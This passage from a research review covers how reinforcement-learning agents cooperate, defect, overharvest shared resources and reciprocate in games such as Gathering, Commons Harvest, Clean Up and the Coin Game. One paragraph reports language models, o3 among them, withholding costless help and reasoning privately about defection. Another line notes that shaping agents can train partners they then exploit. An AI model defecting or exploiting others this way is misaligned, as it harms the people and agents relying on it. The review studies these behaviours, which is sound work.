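The 2017 experiments compared only two network sizes, and the default was very small. A year later, Wang and colleagues' Gathering agents had three convolutional layers, which are designed for images, followed by a layer of 128 units. If difficulty explains the effect, the effect should fade once a network is large enough to learn both behaviours easily, but two sizes are too few to show this.

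No well-known study seems to have repeated the comparison, although researchers have varied network size for other reasons. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), networks with 128 units gave more consistent results than networks with 64. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), which simulated thousands of agents in a world that was not a social dilemma, found that halving or doubling the width of two-layer networks made little difference. The number of layers mattered much more. Every population whose networks had one narrow layer died out, but so did half of those with three wide layers. Widening a network and adding layers can therefore have different effects, and a larger network isn't always more capable.

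A larger network may also change an agent's incentives by improving its aim. An agent that aims well gains more from shooting than one that usually misses, so better aim raises T, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. Agents with larger networks may have fired more in Gathering because aggression was easier for them to learn, because it earned them more reward, or both.

Scarcity alone can also reverse the effect of using more sophisticated agents. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven small language models repeatedly chose between using a shared resource and holding back. When the resource had room for fewer than about half of them, groups that combined different models with learning overloaded it more often than a simple baseline did. With more room, they overloaded it less often. Holding back takes no more skill than using the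 resource, so difficulty can't explain the reversal. However, sophistication here did not mean network size, so the parallel with Gathering and Wolfpack is loose.

Some of the more capable language models also cooperate less than weaker ones when cooperation takes no skill. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found this for reasoning models in a public goods game. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves. One of them, OpenAI's o3, reasoned explicitly about defection in 39.3% of its private notes, while Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Leibo and colleagues present their agents as a model of the part of cooperation that comes from habit, not conscious deliberation, and make no claim about this kind of reasoning.

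*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) tested the role of difficulty more directly, by keeping the rewards the same and making cooperation harder to carry out. Two agents share a grid of 5 by 5 squares with a stag and two plants. An agent that reaches a plant gets 2 points. If both agents stand on the stag's square, each gets 25, but an agent that stands there alone loses 1. Each agent's part in the episode ends with its first reward. The stag either walks towards the nearest agent or moves at random. The agents' starting squares are either fixed or random, and so is the stag's, which makes eight versions.

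In five versions, the agents mostly learned to hunt together. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they almost always settled for plants. Twelve times as much training and a search for better learning settings made no difference.

Incentives are a poor explanation for this failure. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, note that independent learners choose the safe option when the payoff for hunting alone is low enough. But in this game the risk is small compared with the prize. If p is the chance that the partner also hunts, hunting has the higher average payoff when 25p − (1 − p) > 2, or when p exceeds 3/26 (about 12%). Hunting is also the "risk-dominant" choice by the usual definition, because it earns more on average when the partner is equally likely to pick either option (12 points, while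 foraging earns 2). Yasir and colleagues apply the term to foraging instead.

They also trained a single network to control both agents and maximise their combined reward. It failed in the same three versions, where distrust between the agents couldn't have been the cause. Agents that started from scratch didn't find joint hunting in those versions, but they could learn it when the researchers first removed the reward for plants and restored it later. Pairs trained this way went on to earn far more than plants alone could give them.

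The test doesn't completely separate difficulty from incentive, because hunts also fail more often when the stag moves at random. As a result, two trained hunters averaged between 8 and 15 points each instead of 25, though that was still more than four times what two foragers earned. More randomness didn't always make cooperation harder. Agents with fixed starting squares learned to hunt a randomly moving stag when its starting square was also random, but not when it always started in the centre. Yasir and colleagues didn't vary the size of the networks, so their results support the claim that difficulty affects which behaviour agents learn, but not that larger networks overcome it.

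## What happens when many learners share a resource or a public good?

An agent that strips a shared orchard harms everyone who uses it, but its own share of the harm shrinks as the group grows. Likewise, when an agent does useful work, most of the benefit goes to others, and its own share shrinks as the group grows. Researchers usually study these problems in the games Commons Harvest, where cooperating means leaving apples unpicked, and Clean Up (also written Cleanup), where it means doing a job that earns no points.

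### The rules

In Commons Harvest, often called Harvest, an agent earns 1 point for each apple. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch with no apples left stays bare until the episode ends. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) adapted the game from laboratory experiments with people. Each agent has a beam, as in Gathering, but here a single hit removes the target for 25 steps.

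In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard away from a river. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples. An agent can clean the river but must leave the orchard to do so, and any agent can pick the apples that result. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which new waste appears with a probability of 0.5 per step until it covers 40% of the river, at which point apples stop growing. Each episode starts with slightly more waste than that, so no agent can get any reward until one of them cleans the river.

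Hughes and colleagues call Harvest a commons dilemma, because each agent has an incentive to deplete a resource they all share. Clean Up is a public goods dilemma, because an agent has to give up reward to provide something that benefits them all. In both games, the selfish choice brings immediate reward and does damage later.

### What one extra apple costs

In the 2017 version of Commons Harvest, the chance that an empty square refills in a given step depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it. The chance is zero with no apples nearby, 1% with one or two, 5% with three or four, and 10% with five or more. An empty square with one or two apples nearby therefore takes 100 steps to refill on average, and one with at least five takes 10.

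A hypothetical patch has five squares in the shape of a plus sign, so every square is within two squares of all the others. In this example, the agents always leave the same number of apples unpicked and pick each new one as soon as it grows.

| Apples left standing | Empty squares | Chance of regrowth on each, per step | New apples per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5% | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 5% | 100 |
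| 2 | 3 | 1% | 30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1% | 40 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The group does best by leaving three apples in the patch. If an agent eats one of these three, it gains 1 point, but the patch then needs about 34 steps to grow back to three. The group would have picked about 3.4 apples in that time, so eating the extra apple leaves the group about 2.4 points worse off.

The agent that ate the apple loses overall only if few enough agents share the patch. If three share it equally, its part of the loss is 1.1 apples, which is more than it gained. With four, its part falls to 0.85, so it gains more than it loses. Impatience strengthens the incentive to overharvest. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total later loss is worth only 2.5 apples, so overharvesting benefits the agent even when three share the patch.

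Eating the last apple does much more harm. With 600 steps left, a single apple could restore the patch to three in about 60 steps, after which the group could pick about 54 more. The agent that eats it gains 1 point, but the group loses all of those future apples. If a neighbour is about to eat it anyway, though, leaving it achieves nothing.

### Four measures of a group

When agents learn alone, their returns show how well they are doing. In a group, one agent's return can rise while the resource collapses. Perolat and colleagues therefore defined four measures of the whole group. For N agents in an episode of T steps, where Rᵢ is the return of agent i, they are as follows, each averaged over episodes:

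- Efficiency: U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T. This is the group's total reward per step.
- Equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ). This is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- Sustainability: S = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects a reward.
- Peace: P = (NT − steps lost to removals) / T, counting the steps lost by all agents together. This is the average number of agents in play.

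Suppose three agents earn 60, 30 and 0 points. The differences, counted in both directions, add up to 240, and the denominator is 2 × 3 × 90 = 540, so equality is 1 − 240/540, or about 0.56. If one agent took everything, equality would be 1/3, the minimum for three agents. With twelve agents, the minimum would be 1/12.

Sustainability is about 500 if agents harvest steadily throughout a 1,000-step episode, and about 250 if they harvest steadily until the apples run out halfway through. If each of twelve agents spends 100 of the 1,000 steps out of play, peace is 10.8.

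None of these measures is enough alone. Equality is perfect when all agents earn the same low reward, and sustainability can be high for a group that picks only a few apples late in the episode. Both measures are undefined if nobody earns anything, as in Clean Up when nobody cleans.

For Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues added a count of the waste cells that agents cleaned. The group's total is more informative than the number of cleaners, because fewer cleaners can mean either free-riding or a division of labour, as Guo and colleagues note in *OpenSocialJax*.

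### Collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map, where it learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. They then trained a group of independent learners on a larger map, where one agent couldn't pick all the apples but several easily could. The agents were deep Q-networks with the same default size as those in Gathering. Training went through three phases.

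For about the first 900 episodes, the agents harvested too poorly to deplete the apples. At first they moved at random and picked whatever they came across. They also stopped using the beam, because it brought no benefit while apples were plentiful. Efficiency was close to its peak during this period.

Then the agents got better at harvesting and all learned to head for the densest patches, which left the apples no time to grow back. By about step 500 of an episode, there were none left. At the lowest point, every agent was worse off, and the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when its members moved at random.

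The group began to recover at about episode 1,500. As in Gathering, agents learned to remove their rivals when apples were scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

The agents had not learned to share the apples peacefully. Each hit from the beam took an agent out of play for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the apples had more time to grow back. If each of twelve agents were out of play for a quarter of an episode, for example, an average of only nine would be harvesting. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

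Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use of a shared resource. Their experiment supports this for agents that can use a beam to remove one another with almost no loss to themselves, but the version without the beam is evidence against the general claim.

### Private territories

An agent that controls a patch alone has good reason to protect it, because it will collect all the later apples. To test whether agents would learn this, one experiment let only one of twelve agents use the beam. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out and left enough apples for the patch to regrow. It collected more than the other agents, which generally stripped the rest of the map. People have divided resources in similar ways, particularly in fisheries.

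In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and the researchers varied the walls on the map. Where each region had a single entrance, an agent could easily keep others out, and rewards became more unequal. The first agent to learn to do this took most of the apples for a long time. When one region was also more fertile, the other agents never caught up. On maps with several entrances or no walls, the first learner had no such advantage.

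These results complicate the idea that attacking is defection. Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for agents with and without the beam. After 3,000 training episodes, agents earned more by using it whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all of them to use it. The group earned most when seven agents didn't use it and the rest did. Some attacks therefore helped the group, but the agents attacked more than was best for it.

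### Clean Up in 2018

Hughes and colleagues trained agents in groups of five with a policy gradient method. The agents could fine one another with a beam that took 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Purely self-interested agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either Clean Up or Harvest. Agents that also disliked earning more than others did much better in Clean Up, where two of the five regularly cleaned large amounts of waste.

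*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) uses a Schelling diagram to check that Clean Up is a social dilemma. The researchers created defectors by removing their ability to clean, and used a small group reward to encourage cooperators to clean. The paper lists greed, but not fear, among the conditions that the diagram met, and reports the same pattern for human players.

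Fear is absent for much the same reason as in OpenCleanup, since defectors that can't clean never get an apple. The test shows that an agent gains by leaving the cleaning to others once enough of them clean, but not why agents that are free to clean fail to start.

Hughes and colleagues did not compare their agents with agents trained on the group's total reward. They wanted to find out how cooperation emerges among individuals, and a group reward gives agents a shared goal from the start. They also argued that such training works less well as groups grow, because each agent receives more reward for things it did not cause. Later researchers have made this comparison.

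### Own reward or group reward?

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic comparison, using *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of nine games, most of them from the Melting Pot collection. They trained agents mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. A single network controlled all the agents in a game, though separate networks gave nearly identical results.

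The researchers varied how much weight each agent gave to another agent's reward relative to its own. With a weight of 0, an agent learns only from its own reward, and with a weight of 1, all agents learn from the group's total. The table gives the mean returns for five of the games.

| Game | 0 (own reward) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (group's total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
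| Commons Harvest, two closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone for 1 point or mine gold together for 8 points each. In Gift Refinement, tokens triple in number when an agent gives them away. Agents that learned only from their own reward did worst in every game, but the amount of sharing needed differed between games.

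On the open Harvest map, a weight of 0.25 had almost no effect and a weight of 0.5 had a large one, as one would expect if overharvesting stops being worthwhile for an agent somewhere between the two. With seven agents, these weights correspond to keeping 40% and 25% of one's own reward, and the threshold of 29% to 33% that Willis and colleagues estimated for Commons Harvest lies in that range. The agreement is only rough because the two versions of the game differ. In *SocialJax*, an empty square with one apple nearby takes 1,000 steps to refill on average, ten times as long as in the 2017 game.

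Improving results took less sharing when the apples grew in two rooms with one entrance each than when they grew on an open map. An agent that strips one room must find the entrance to the other before it can do more damage, so a single defector harms the group less.

Clean Up is the exception, because agents did best when they kept some interest in their own reward. In other recent experiments too, agents with only their own reward did badly in this game. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that they failed to learn effectively in groups of four, with two agents starting near the river and two near the orchard. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), purely selfish agents did worst even in groups of two.

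### Is selfishness the problem, or learning?

The gap between the first and last columns is not necessarily due to selfishness, because agents can fail to cooperate for two different reasons. In an incentive failure, they know how to cooperate but earn more by not doing so. In a learning failure, they never find the cooperative policy, or never find out what it is worth. A low score does not show which failure occurred.

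Training agents on the group's total reward can identify some learning failures, because agents with the same goal have no conflict of interest. It did so in the stag-hunting experiment of Yasir and colleagues. In Clean Up, agents trained this way scored 970, while agents that gave others' rewards half weight scored 1,780. Selfishness can't explain the 810-point difference, because the lower-scoring agents were less selfish.

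Guo and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is the credit assignment problem. An agent that learns from the group's total is also rewarded for apples that six others pick, so it is hard to tell which of its own actions helped. The second is that learning from the total can produce "lazy agents", which do nothing useful and still receive the full reward. Lazy agents resemble free-riders, but they have no motive to free-ride. The two groups cleaned about the same number of river tiles (110 with the group's total and 107 with half weight), which suggests that much of the difference lay in how well they picked apples or when and where they cleaned.

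*SocialJax* also tests value decomposition networks, which add up a separate value estimate for each agent and learn from the group's total reward. These agents have no conflict of interest, yet in Clean Up they cleaned only 14 tiles, hardly more than the 9 cleaned by selfish PPO agents. Someone who saw only this behaviour could easily mistake it for free-riding.

Success is harder to interpret when agents are trained on the group's total reward. It shows that the learning method can find a cooperative policy under that reward. If the same method fails with individual rewards, selfishness may be the reason, but switching to individual rewards also makes the task harder to learn.

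In an invented example, an agent's cleaning produces 14 extra apples, which seven agents share equally. If the cleaner is rewarded for the group's total, it receives 14 points, many of them while it is still at the river. Rewarded only for its own apples, it receives 2 points, and only after it has walked back to the orchard. Even if those 2 points were worth the effort, the agent might never learn that they came from cleaning.

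The need for several cleaners makes the discovery even harder. In the *SocialJax* version, apples don't grow unless at least three agents cooperate. If each of seven agents independently spent a tenth of its time cleaning, three or more would be cleaning at once only 2.6% of the time. An agent that cleans alone gets no reward for it, so it has no reason to continue.

The selfish agents scored 0 because they had learned to pick apples but not to clean. When Guo and colleagues placed them among enough cooperators, they earned more than the cooperators did. The Schelling diagram confirms that free-riding earns more reward than cleaning when others clean, but a group with no cleaners has no apples to pick.

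A better test is to teach agents the necessary skills first and then let them pursue their own rewards. Willis and colleagues did this by adding agents one at a time, without sharing rewards, before they estimated the self-interest level.

In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven agents. The agents in these larger groups had already learned to harvest sustainably, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the collapse. Each agent bore a smaller share of the future harm in a larger group, so overharvesting became worthwhile for each agent, as in the example of the plus-shaped patch. Difficulty in learning still plays some part, because coordination is also harder with more agents.

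In Clean Up, by contrast, the total reward rose steadily and never collapsed as the group grew to seven, with the growth of apples and pollution scaled to the group's size. Learning to clean was so difficult that the researchers first capped the pollution at 40%, so that any cleaning at all would produce some apples. They then started every agent with the best policy from this easier game.

Selfish agents that already know how to clean can therefore keep the apples growing, while those that learn from scratch in *SocialJax* earn 0. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different versions of the game and different networks, but it suggests that selfish agents fail in Clean Up in large part because they don't learn to clean. Selfishness still lowers the total reward, since the agents in Willis and colleagues' study earned more in total once they shared enough of their rewards.

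## Can tit-for-tat work when cooperation is not a single move?

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, which is easy when every move is either "cooperate" or "defect". In a game of movement, an agent has to recognise defection from a sequence of steps and turns, and know how to cooperate and punish in response. Researchers have built agents that can do this in two-player games, mostly by training a cooperative policy and a punishing policy and adding a rule for switching between them. These agents do less well when chance hides what the partner did, or when punishment also harms agents that did not defect.

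### The Coin Game

The usual test is the Coin Game, also called Coins, which appeared earlier in a version with unequal payoffs. In the standard version, a red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

Suppose 100 coins appear, half of each colour. If both agents take only their own colour, each gets 50 points. If both take coins of either colour and split each colour evenly, each earns 50 points from the coins it takes. Each also loses 2 points for each of the 25 coins of its own colour that the other takes, so it ends with 0. If only one agent is greedy and reaches half of the other's coins first, it gets 75 points, while the restrained agent earns 25, loses 50 and ends with −25. Greed (75 − 50) and fear (0 − (−25)) are both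 25, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A single step reveals little about which policy the partner is following. A blue agent that moves towards a red coin may be about to take it, or may be heading for the middle of the board to wait for the next coin.

### Keeping a tally of the partner's gains

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed an agent that can practise a game beforehand but then plays it only once, with a partner it has never met. It therefore has to notice and answer defection within a single game. They call the method approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. It has five steps:

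1. Train two policies. Two agents that each maximise the sum of both rewards learn the cooperative policy. Two agents that each maximise their own reward learn the selfish policy, which later serves as the punishment.
2. Check each action. While it cooperates, the agent compares the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they match, the partner has gained nothing.
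3. Estimate the gain. If they differ, the agent simulates many continuations from the partner's actual action and many from the recommended one, with both agents cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is its gain from deviating.
4. Add up the gains. The agent keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
5. Punish for a limited time. Once the total passes the threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1. The agent then resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

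For example, suppose the partner gained 1 point by taking a coin, α is 2, and each step of mutual selfishness earns the partner 0.1 points less than cooperation would. The punishment then has to last slightly more than 20 steps.

The tally counts gains, not unusual actions, so the agent doesn't punish a partner for taking an unexpected route to its own coin. For comparison, Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a strategy called Grim, which turns selfish for good the first time the partner's action differs from the cooperative policy's choice. The table shows the average points each row's agent earned in Coins.

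| | Against cooperative | Against selfish | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Selfish** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| **amTFT** | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| **Grim** | 109 | 2 | 33 |

Grim scored almost the same as the selfish policy, even against a partner that always cooperated. amTFT made cooperation the better choice for its partner, which earned 65 points by cooperating and 32 by being selfish. amTFT still lost 14 points against a selfish partner, because it can punish only after a defection and tries to cooperate again after each punishment. Two amTFT agents earned 63 points each instead of 68, probably because estimation errors sometimes triggered a punishment.

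Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating if, in every state, the advantage of continued cooperation over mutual selfishness is large enough compared with the most the partner could gain from one deviation. The proof assumes that estimates are exact and that all cooperative policies work equally well with one another. In practice, the agent also needs a simulator of the game and a full view of what the partner does.

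They built the switching rule by hand because the agents they trained with a policy gradient method on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma did not reliably learn to cooperate. These agents remembered the previous round, so they could have learned tit-for-tat. But they reliably learned to cooperate only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent did, in which case the game was no longer a dilemma.

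### Judging the partner by one's own rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, replaced the tally with a simpler test. Their agent, called CCC after the title, looks only at the total reward it has received so far. It simulates one batch of games between two cooperators and another in which a cooperator meets a selfish agent, and computes a threshold for each time step:

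threshold = (1 − λ) × (low total among cooperators) + λ × (average total against a selfish agent)

In one of their games, the low total was the 10th percentile of totals from cooperative games, and λ was 0.05. If the two totals are 80 and 40 at some step, the threshold is 78. The agent cooperates when its own total is above the threshold and plays the selfish policy when it is below.

That game was Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. An agent can catch young fish for 1 point, or leave them to swim to the other side and mature, where its partner can catch them for 3 points. An agent can't check whether its partner is sparing young fish, but it can notice when few mature fish arrive. CCC agents cooperated with cooperative partners and soon stopped selfish ones from fully exploiting them. A partner can end a punishment early by giving the agent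 extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer compare to apologising with flowers.

The test wrongly detects defection when an agent's rewards are low for reasons its partner didn't cause. With the settings above, slightly fewer than one in ten games between perfectly behaved cooperators would be below the threshold at any given step. A lower threshold would reduce these false alarms but take longer to detect real defectors. Longer games help because luck averages out, and the method's theoretical guarantees apply only in the long run.

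Peysakhovich and Lerer demonstrated the problem in a version of Pong. Normally, a player that scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2, so cooperators hit the ball gently back and forth. In the risky version, the other player loses 20 points 10% of the time and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2.

| | Points against its own copy | Points against a selfish partner, relative to a selfish agent | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of being selfish |
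|---|---|---|---|
| **CCC, ordinary Pong** | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| **amTFT, ordinary Pong** | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| **CCC, risky Pong** | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| **amTFT, risky Pong** | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In risky Pong, CCC's partner did better by being selfish. CCC has no evidence of defection until it loses something, and about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) it can concede ten points without a loss. amTFT is less affected by luck because it estimates the average effect of an action as soon as the partner takes it. However, amTFT did worse than CCC in both versions of Pong when each played against a copy of itself.

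### Detecting degrees of cooperation

Both methods switch between full cooperation and full selfishness, although a partner may be somewhere in between. The blends that Wang and colleagues made of cooperative and selfish policies let an agent match its partner more closely:

blended policy = w × cooperative policy + (1 − w) × selfish policy

Suppose that in some state of Gathering the cooperative policy fires the beam 2% of the time and the selfish policy 40% (invented numbers). With w = 0.7, the blend fires 13.4% of the time.

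Wang and colleagues' network for recognising defectors also estimates the partner's w from recent states of the game (50 in Gathering). They trained it only on full cooperation and full selfishness, but its estimates for blends of the two rose almost linearly with the true values. The agent then moves its own w towards the estimate, by 2% of the distance per step in Gathering, so a brief misreading has little effect.

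It also aims to be slightly more cooperative than its partner. Without this bonus, two agents that both started selfish could keep copying each other's selfishness forever. With it, such pairs reached full cooperation in Gathering and in a second game, Apple-Pear, where one agent prefers apples and the other pears. They got there faster in Apple-Pear, partly because both selfish and cooperative agents there pick up a nearby favourite fruit, so a selfish agent can look cooperative when its interests don't conflict with its partner's.

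The smoothing makes the agent slow to react, because at 2% per step it needs about 34 steps to move halfway towards a new estimate. After the partner changes its policy, the 50 states also include its earlier behaviour for a while. Wang and colleagues found that detection became less accurate when the partner changed its policy quickly.

### Learning to reciprocate

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents to reciprocate while they learned the game. One agent, the "innovator", maximises its own reward. The others, called "imitators", also receive an intrinsic reward, an extra term in training that the game itself doesn't pay:

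intrinsic reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

An action's niceness is the change it causes in the other agent's expected return. Recent actions count more than older ones. A network learns to estimate niceness from the innovator's behaviour and the imitator's rewards, and the imitator then applies the same network to its own behaviour. In Coins, the network gave an average score of −0.35 for taking the other agent's coin and almost exactly 0 for everything else.

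When an innovator behaves selfishly, the imitators soon do the same, which gives it a reason to behave less selfishly. In Coins, an innovator and an imitator earned more in total than two selfish learners, but they cooperated less than amTFT agents. Eccles and colleagues suggest that amTFT teaches its partner more effectively because its sharp switches between two policies make its response clearer.

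The imitators also greatly increased the total reward in Clean Up and Harvest when four of them played with one innovator. In Clean Up, the innovator went to the river regularly and several imitators followed. When the researchers put copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning, they soon cleaned less. The innovator had therefore learned to clean because of how the imitators responded.

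Imitators that learned to choose the same actions as the innovator, but without the niceness reward, did no better than selfish agents.

These experiments only partly test reciprocity under limited vision. Each agent saw only part of the map, but the niceness network received the innovator's observations and actions directly. This matters because, as Du and colleagues note, partial observation is usual in research on mixed-motive games. The network also requires both agents to have the same actions, observations and payoffs, since it evaluates the imitator using what it learned about the innovator. In Coins, the researchers had to swap the colours in the innovator's view to meet this requirement.

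### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these methods, which uses only the agent's own rewards. The agent estimates its partner's interests by evaluating the situation as if it were in the partner's place.

The agent learns Q(s, a, b), its expected return in state s when it takes action a and the partner takes action b. From the partner's past behaviour, a second model predicts the partner's reply b̂ to each possible action a. The agent then swaps the roles and treats Q(s, b̂, a), its own value for taking b̂ while the other takes a, as the partner's value. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this value and a punishing policy by subtracting it:

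Q_C(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α_C Q(s, b̂, a)

Q_D(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) − α_D Q(s, b̂, a)

The table applies this to one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, which Morri and colleagues also use. Both weights are 1, and the prediction of the partner's action is correct.

| Agent | Partner | Own value | Partner's estimated value | Q_C | Q_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
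| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, cooperating has a higher Q_C than defecting, and defecting has a higher Q_D than cooperating. The result for Q_C holds for any α_C above 1/3, a threshold that corresponds to the self-interest level of 3/4 for these payoffs.

When two agents both used the cooperative policy, they reached the best possible total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma, even when their payoffs were unequal. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2, so players gain by undercutting each other until both name 2.

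The cooperative policy is easy to exploit because it also cooperates with defectors. Against a selfish PPO learner, it averaged 0.7 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma while the PPO agent averaged 3.7. In the Traveler's Dilemma, it averaged 4.9 and the PPO agent 8.5.

To prevent this, Morri and colleagues added a switching rule. At each step, the agent calculates a shortfall δ. This is the value it would expect if the partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value given the partner's actual action. It adds the shortfall to a running total:

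G ← max(0, G + δ)

When G passes a threshold, the agent plays the punishing policy for K steps, resets G to zero and returns to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defection against a cooperating agent adds about 3 to G if only the current round counts. Good behaviour can reduce G but never below zero, so a partner can't offset later defections in advance. Unlike amTFT, which tallies the partner's gains, this rule tallies the agent's own losses, so it doesn't need the partner's rewards.

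The next table shows the total reward of both agents. In the last two columns, a PPO agent played against a switching agent that either had trained in advance or was still learning.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO and pre-trained agent | PPO and learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

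These results are strong, but in all three games each choice is still a single visible move. The only game in the study where agents move around is CleanUp-Lite, a small version of Clean Up in which two agents can also zap each other out of play for five rounds. Two PPO agents earned a total of 14. The total was 16 when a PPO agent played with a switching agent, and 18 when it played with one that always used the cooperative policy. This ranking is uncertain, since each pairing had five runs and the margins of error were 2 to 5 points, but there is no sign that switching helped more than always cooperating.

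The likely reason is that the switching agent punished by zapping. It tried to zap its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 times when cooperative agents played each other. Its PPO partner did clean somewhat more, but it couldn't clean or pick apples while it was out of play.

Another possible weakness is that the formula, as written, swaps the agents' actions but not their positions. If the agent is at the river and its partner is in the orchard, the formula estimates what the partner's action would be worth at the river. This can't cause errors in a matrix game because players have no positions. The training formula also averages over the partner's actual policy, although Morri and colleagues say the method doesn't need access to that policy. They tested the method only with two players who saw the whole state, and did not add noise to the partner's actions.

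### When punishment can't be aimed

In a group, an agent that stops cooperating often harms everyone. In the earlier public goods game, where five players can each put $1 into a fund that triples, a single defector gets $3.40 and the other four get $2.40 each. If those four retaliate by keeping their dollars, everyone gets $1, so the defector loses $2.40 and the four retaliators lose $1.40 each. Players who can't tell who defected first may also treat the retaliation as a new defection and never return to cooperation.

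Eccles and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving the imitators in each group only one innovator to copy. With two selfish innovators, one that cleaned the river could lose out because the imitators were copying the other. Eccles and colleagues add that a method like amTFT needs a clear cooperative policy for each agent, which a group may not have. In Clean Up, the group's total reward is highest when some agents clean while others pick apples, so an agent that never cleans may still be cooperating.

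Sometimes an agent can't repay the one that helped it. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which help has to travel in a circle. In its game Collect, four agents live in separate rooms. An agent gets 2 points whenever anyone collects a coin of its colour, but loses 1 point when it collects a coin of another colour.

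Suppose A's room has coins only for B, B's room only for C, and C's room only for A. If each collects one coin, each loses 1 point and gains 2. Ordinary tit-for-tat between pairs breaks this arrangement, because B never receives anything from C and so stops helping C. C can't punish B directly. It can only stop helping A, which has done nothing wrong, and this punishes B only if A then stops helping B.

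Le Gléau and colleagues therefore gave each agent a separate degree of cooperation towards every other agent. Each agent estimates who could help whom and who is doing so, and looks for circles through which its help will come back to it. If one agent defects, the others can try to form a smaller circle without it. In their experiments this worked better than selfish behaviour, although the agents struggled to work out who could help whom.

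## Can an agent bring about cooperation by influencing how others learn?

In the reciprocity experiments of Eccles and colleagues, one agent learned to clean a river because of how its imitators responded. In opponent shaping, this kind of influence is the goal, and an agent chooses its behaviour for its effect on what another agent will learn. Researchers in this field use "opponent" for any other player, including one worth cooperating with.

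An agent can shape others without a hand-written rule for punishing defectors and without valuing other agents' rewards. In small games, selfish agents that shape each other have learned to reciprocate. But a selfish agent can also use its influence to train a partner that it then exploits.

### Looking ahead to the partner's next step

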